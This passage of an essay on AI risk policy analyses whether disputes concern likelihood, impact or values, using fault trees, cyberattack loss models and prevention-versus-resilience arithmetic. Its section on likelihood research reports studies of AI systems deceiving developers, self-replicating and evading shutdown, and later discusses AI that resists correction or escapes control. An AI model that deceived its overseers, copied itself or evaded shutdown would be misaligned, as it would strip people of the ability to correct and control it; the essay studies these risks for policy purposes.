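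Critics of AI companions often combine both kinds of argument. Some say that companions replace human partners, which researchers could test by tracking whether users' relationships weaken. Some also say that a simulation can't be a genuine relationship, which no such study could settle. A critic who would still object if users gained friends is relying at least partly on the second argument.

A claim that sounds factual can also contain a value judgement. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described machines designed to capture human intimacy as "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, imagined AI systems as realistic members of a team. The models classified this conflict as factual, although calling something a weapon already implies that it does harm.

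The same difficulty arises with political persuasion. Simon and Altay call persuasion an essential part of democracy, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI might leave citizens better informed. If an AI changes a voter's mind by telling her true things she didn't know, some people will call that education and others manipulation.

People who object only to false claims need to know how accurate a model is. In the British experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* describes earlier experiments in which some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate. But people who think no company should quietly steer its users' political views would object even if everything the chatbot said was true.

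## What each kind of disagreement implies for research and policy

Research can't settle a disagreement about values, but many disagreements about AI risk are at least partly about facts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise studying causes when people disagree about likelihood, and effects when they disagree about impact. Engineers already have a tool for each kind of study.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts, human errors and outside shocks that could produce it. An event tree works forwards, with a branch for each safeguard that might succeed or fail. For an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, the fault tree would cover the possible causes of a shutdown, and the event tree would cover its possible consequences.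 In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale study to use both methods.

### Research on likelihood

People who disagree about whether an AI system will escape human control can start by testing for the abilities and tendencies it would need to do so. Capability tests check whether a system can do things like copy itself to another computer, and propensity tests check whether it tends to do things like deceive its developers.

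Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight such properties. Three raters judged whether each test measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This term describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

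Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. The two studies of autonomous replication conflicted. On balance, the evidence was against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances.

None of the 19 studies scored highly for how well its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. Letting a system replicate across the real internet, for example, could cause the accident the test is meant to predict. The studies cover only models released up to mid-2025, so the results may not hold for today's systems. But the sample probably contains too many striking positive results, because null results attract less attention. A worried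 reader can blame the weak evidence on the limits of testing, while a sceptic can reply that even the most dramatic studies didn't show much.

Even a realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If a system tries to evade shutdown in 0.3% of runs, evaluators who run 1,000 trials still have about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A company that ran the same system a million times a day would face about 3,000 attempts a day.

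Records of real incidents can fill some of this gap, but researchers also need to know how much people use the systems. If reported incidents double in a year when use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. Reporting is also patchy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists chose to cover. They also find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI.

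Better evidence of this kind may not narrow disagreement about extinction much, since even the best shared crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was expected to close only a small part of the gap. It should help more with fraud or cyberattacks, which happen often enough for researchers to count.

### Research on impact

An event tree can show which consequences people should study. Suppose A and B agree about the chance of a grid shutdown but not about the chance that it would cause mass deaths. (The numbers are invented.)

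| After a shutdown | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays off for more than three days | 25% | 20% |
| If so, hospitals and water supplies fail | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of mass deaths | 20% | 2% |

A and B differ tenfold overall, but almost all of the difference comes from the second row, so a study of how fast engineers can restart the grid would barely help. They need to know how much fuel hospitals store for their generators, whether lorries could deliver more without working phones or petrol pumps, and how long water companies can keep pumping. Emergency planners can model some of this and test the rest in drills.

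Data from past blackouts help only if the systems haven't changed much. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. If operators come to depend on AI to run the grid, they may find it harder to restart the grid by hand. Short blackouts are also a poor guide to long ones, because a hospital that copes well for ten hours may run out of fuel on the third day.

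Researchers can use field experiments to study harms that build up slowly. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot was useful because it measured both how often users encountered the argument in ordinary conversations and how they responded to it.

Following up real failures is slower than testing but can correct earlier test results. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that seemed accurate in the company's own validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. That gives a failure rate, but to measure the impact, researchers would also have to find out how many patients were harmed. Doctors may have caught many of the missed cases themselves, or the false alerts may have distracted them from other patients.

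Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety research concentrates too much on harmful capabilities and neglects what happens downstream of them. This may be partly for convenience, since a laboratory can test a model at any time but can study a disaster only after it happens.

### A model that estimates every step

Researchers who aren't sure where a disagreement lies can estimate all the steps separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four factors:

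expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The total damage is $20 million a year. An expert who thinks AI will double the number of groups and an expert who thinks it will double the damage per success will both predict $40 million a year. The expert who expects more groups should look for evidence in police and intelligence records, and the one who expects more damage per success should look in insurance claims.

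The researchers estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks of hacking skill. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model simulating five different experts.

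The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. But some of these quantities, such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts, determine how often attacks happen, so this doesn't mean that the experts disagreed more about impact than about likelihood. Murray and colleagues also point out that a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts' estimates can be.

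For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The simulated results for the other attacks may therefore be too low.

In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss. No single factor explained most of the change across all nine. Murray and colleagues used the same method as A and B to divide the change among the factors, taking the logarithm of each factor's increase. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will help experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

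Similar models of biological attacks are less complete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the casualties per successful attack, but gives no values for the number of attacks or the casualties. It calculates the chance of success from a series of steps that must all succeed. AI might help a lot with finding information, but an attacker would still have to make and handle the pathogen.

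Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing the physical work, which gives a 0.2% chance of success overall. AI that supplied perfect information would raise this to 1%. One person could truthfully say that AI makes a successful attack five times as likely, and another that the attack would still fail 99% of the time. The chance of success could rise above 1% if AI-run laboratories and automated DNA synthesis made the physical work easier.

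Analysts also need very different kinds of evidence for these models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends combining data on how people use AI, incident reports, capability tests and uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to cause harm. Incident reports are the most direct evidence of damage. Analysts who rely on the other three could have good evidence for their estimate of likelihood but very little for their estimate of impact.

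Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Traditional methods assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI. Any route to disaster that the analysts leave out counts as impossible.

### Why the diagnosis mostly affects the budget

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that policy on high-likelihood risks can centre on *prevention*, meaning measures that make the event less likely. But the arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that people who disagree about likelihood should argue about prevention, while people who disagree about impact should argue about *resilience*, meaning measures that reduce the harm if the event happens.

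Suppose the charity's board members now agree that an engineered pandemic would kill 1,000,000 people, but A still thinks it has a 20% chance and B a 1% chance. They can fund a prevention programme that cuts the likelihood by 30% or a resilience programme that cuts the deaths by 30%.

| | Expected deaths now | With prevention | With resilience | Lives saved by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 60,000 |
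| B | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

A and B should both be indifferent between the two programmes. If each programme costs $600 million, A would expect to pay $10,000 for each life saved and B would expect to pay $200,000. A board willing to pay up to $100,000 per life would fund either programme if it accepted A's view, but neither if it accepted B's. If the resilience programme cut deaths by only 20% for the same money, A and B would both prefer prevention.

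The result is the same if they disagree about impact instead. Suppose both give the pandemic a 20% chance, but B expects only 50,000 deaths if it happens. B's expected harm is again 10,000 deaths, and a 30% cut in either factor would again save 3,000 lives. In both cases, the disagreement affects how much A and B want to spend, but not which programme they prefer.

This depends on both of them expecting each programme to have the same proportional effect. Suppose the prevention programme closes one route to a pandemic, which both think accounts for half a percentage point of the risk. Both would then expect the programme to save 5,000 lives. A would now prefer resilience, which A expects to save 60,000 lives, while B would prefer prevention, because B expects resilience to save only 3,000. A is more worried than B because of other routes, which the prevention programme would leave open.

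### Three chances to stop a disaster

Proportional cuts also matter more than absolute ones when a disaster has several stages. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. (This is a narrower meaning of resilience, since response also reduces the harm after the event.) The probability of extinction from a given risk is

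p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction.

If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any of the three would halve that chance, but taking one percentage point off c would reduce it by a tenth, while taking one point off e would reduce it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people can halve most often with the money available.

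They add that a probability close to 100% may be especially hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause global damage, so they would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies rather than on containing the damage. This difficulty is a reason to doubt that policy on high-likelihood risks should centre on prevention. If some AI-enabled fraud is practically certain, banks may do more good by making payments easy to reverse than by trying to stop every attempt.

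In most cases, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. They accept that this applies mainly to large budgets, and that their formula leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions might slow both a pandemic and the research needed to treat it.

The formula also covers only extinction. Halving c would prevent half of all catastrophes, including those that kill millions but not everyone, while halving e would help only in the rare cases where everyone might die. Anyone who also cares about the smaller catastrophes has an extra reason to favour prevention.

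### When people disagree about what works

Knowing the source of a disagreement is most useful when the disagreement affects how well people expect a measure to work. Suppose A and B now agree that an AI-assisted pandemic has a 10% chance and would kill 1,000,000 people. A thinks 80% of the attackers able to cause one would use commercial AI services. B thinks only 10% would, and that the rest would download a free model. Tighter controls on commercial services would stop half the attackers who use them. Better vaccines and early detection would cut deaths by 30%, whichever model the attackers used.

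| Expected lives saved | If A is right | If B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on commercial AI | 40,000 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| Vaccines and early detection | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

A board should choose the controls only if it is more than about 71% sure that A is right. If it finds A and B equally convincing, it should choose vaccines and early detection. When people disagree about causes, a measure that works whatever the cause can be the safer choice.

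The same argument can favour prevention when people disagree about the effects. Suppose A and B agree about how attackers would get into the power grid, but disagree about whether most deaths would come from failed hospitals, cold homes or dirty water. They can't be sure which emergency supplies to buy, but keeping the attackers out would prevent deaths from all three causes.

Research could also help the board by showing whether A or B is right about the pandemic. If each has an even chance of being right, the board could then choose the controls in one case and the vaccines in the other, and save 35,000 lives on average instead of 30,000. The research is therefore worth up to 5,000 expected lives, minus any lives lost because of its cost and the delay.

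This argument is only a starting point, because few measures are as general as those in the example. A vaccine for one virus usually does not protect against another. Some preventive measures also work against many causes, and others help both to prevent an event and to limit its harm. An early warning system might help the authorities stop an attack and help hospitals prepare in case the attack succeeds.

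### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main strategy because they don't expect the underlying disagreement to end. They think AI will affect society gradually, as electricity did, while others fear a superintelligence that nobody can control. They argue that there is no useful set of past cases or precise model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Policymakers should therefore prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

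Narayanan and Kapoor sort these measures into four groups. They think three would be useful whatever happens: protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and adopting practical defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes encouraging competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

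They argue mainly against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They say that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that falling costs will make limits harder to enforce. They add that nonproliferation would leave society exposed if somebody leaked a model, and that if everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone.

The two researchers develop this case in a second essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They estimate that restrictions can keep a dangerous capability out of general use for a few months at most, and would use that time to strengthen defences. They propose screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials to defend against biological attacks. They also want help for schools, hospitals and power grids that can't afford good security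 against cyberattacks.

They point to software that for years has found security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download it, and it became a standard tool for defenders. But they acknowledge that such changes can be painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk. They suggest that it gets less attention because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies much more easily. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so their case for resilience doesn't depend on slow technical progress.

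Much of what these essays call resilience would count as prevention under the definitions used here. For Narayanan and Kapoor, resilience includes reducing the likelihood of harm after a shock, such as a sudden improvement in attackers' abilities. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes a biological attack less likely but doesn't help people already infected. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI itself, not to preventing attacks by other means.

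Doubts about probabilities also don't remove the need to estimate them. A government that wants vaccines because they work against a pandemic whatever its cause must still decide whether to spend $60 million or $6 billion on them, and to decide sensibly it needs some idea of how likely a pandemic is.

### The case for prevention

People who expect irreversible harm reply that resilience is useful only if people survive to recover. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. In the worst cases, an incident after release may be impossible to detect, trace to its cause or undo, so they call monitoring after release necessary but insufficient.

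Stix and colleagues separate the severity of a loss of control from its persistence, or how hard it is to stop. Both kinds they describe cause severe damage, but people can end a "bounded" loss of control, so good emergency plans could save many lives. A "strict" one is hard to interrupt, so most of the effort has to come before it begins.

A hostile AI might also defeat measures that would work against a natural disaster. An isolated shelter could protect people from a virus, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that an agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate its victims' plans for survival. This is an exception to the idea that resilience works whatever the cause.

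Resilience also matters for extinction risk, because responding to an earlier failure can prevent extinction. For example, finding and shutting down an AI that has escaped control counts as both resilience to the escape and prevention of extinction. Those who stress irreversibility have a strong argument for acting before the last point at which people could recover, but that point may come well after the first failure.

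They also disagree about urgency. Uuk and colleagues want sustained investment in testing, but warn regulators against "short-term alarm" and against taking resources from risks with stronger evidence. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, writes that the urgency of governance and alignment work "cannot be overstated". Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions, too, could be hard to reverse, and could permanently expand government power over what people may build and publish.

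A disagreement about likelihood can change which policy people favour, not just how much they would spend on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing powerful open models would save 20,000 lives by helping defenders if AI remains controllable, but cause 1,000,000 deaths if it doesn't. Release saves lives on average only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is below about 2%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% would expect a net gain of 9,800 lives, while someone who puts it at 20% would expect a net loss of 184,000. They would disagree about whether to release the models, but could still agree to fund hospital security, which helps in both cases.

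### Whose judgement should count

One way to settle such disputes would be to let experts judge likelihood and the public judge impact. The chance that somebody can make a deadly virus doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and most voters have no way to estimate it. But virologists have no special knowledge of whether losing a democracy is worse than losing a million lives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise think governments should consider citizens' views as well as experts'.

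Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority based on unconvincing claims. On this view, even a sincere expert forecast of catastrophe may not justify a restriction if other informed people have good reasons to doubt the forecast.

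The proposed division is flawed because impact is partly a factual matter. Epidemiologists are better placed than voters to estimate how many people a virus would kill. In the German survey, the public rated criminal misuse of AI as worse than the destruction of humanity, a ranking that governments should not use as a basis for planning.

Experts also have less authority on likelihood for AI than for bridges or aircraft. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration still had estimates more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks, so the advice a government received would depend largely on which group its advisers came from. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether voters overestimate the risks or experts underestimate them, and they mention that experts may have incentives to play down risks they help to create. Jackson and colleagues argue that who builds and checks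 a risk model can't be cleanly separated from the technical choices in it.

Rewording the event can also turn a question about impact into one about likelihood, so whoever defined the event would decide how much influence each group had.

A better division would separate factual questions from questions of value. Experts from several fields would estimate how likely the event is and what would follow, and say how unsure they are. Voters and their representatives would decide how to weigh deaths against lost freedom or money, who should bear the burden, and how cautious to be when experts disagree. If a restriction on AI would save an expected 3,000 lives but cost $600 million and shut thousands of legitimate researchers out of useful models, biologists could check the estimate of lives saved but would have no special right to decide whether the restriction was worthwhile.

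Disagreements about how cautious to be are the hardest of these to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the principle that governments should not impose restrictions people can reasonably reject. But people who would be exposed to a dangerous model can also reasonably reject that risk, and a government that does nothing overrides their objection.

Legislators could make some of these choices in advance by setting a threshold. Murray and colleagues think a threshold based on expected harm would be easier to agree on than one based on what AI systems can do. Experts would then estimate whether a risk exceeded the threshold. In the pandemic example, A expected 200,000 deaths and B expected 10,000. If the threshold were 5,000 expected deaths, both estimates would exceed it, and the government could act without knowing who was right. If it were 50,000, the government would have to decide whose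 estimate to use.
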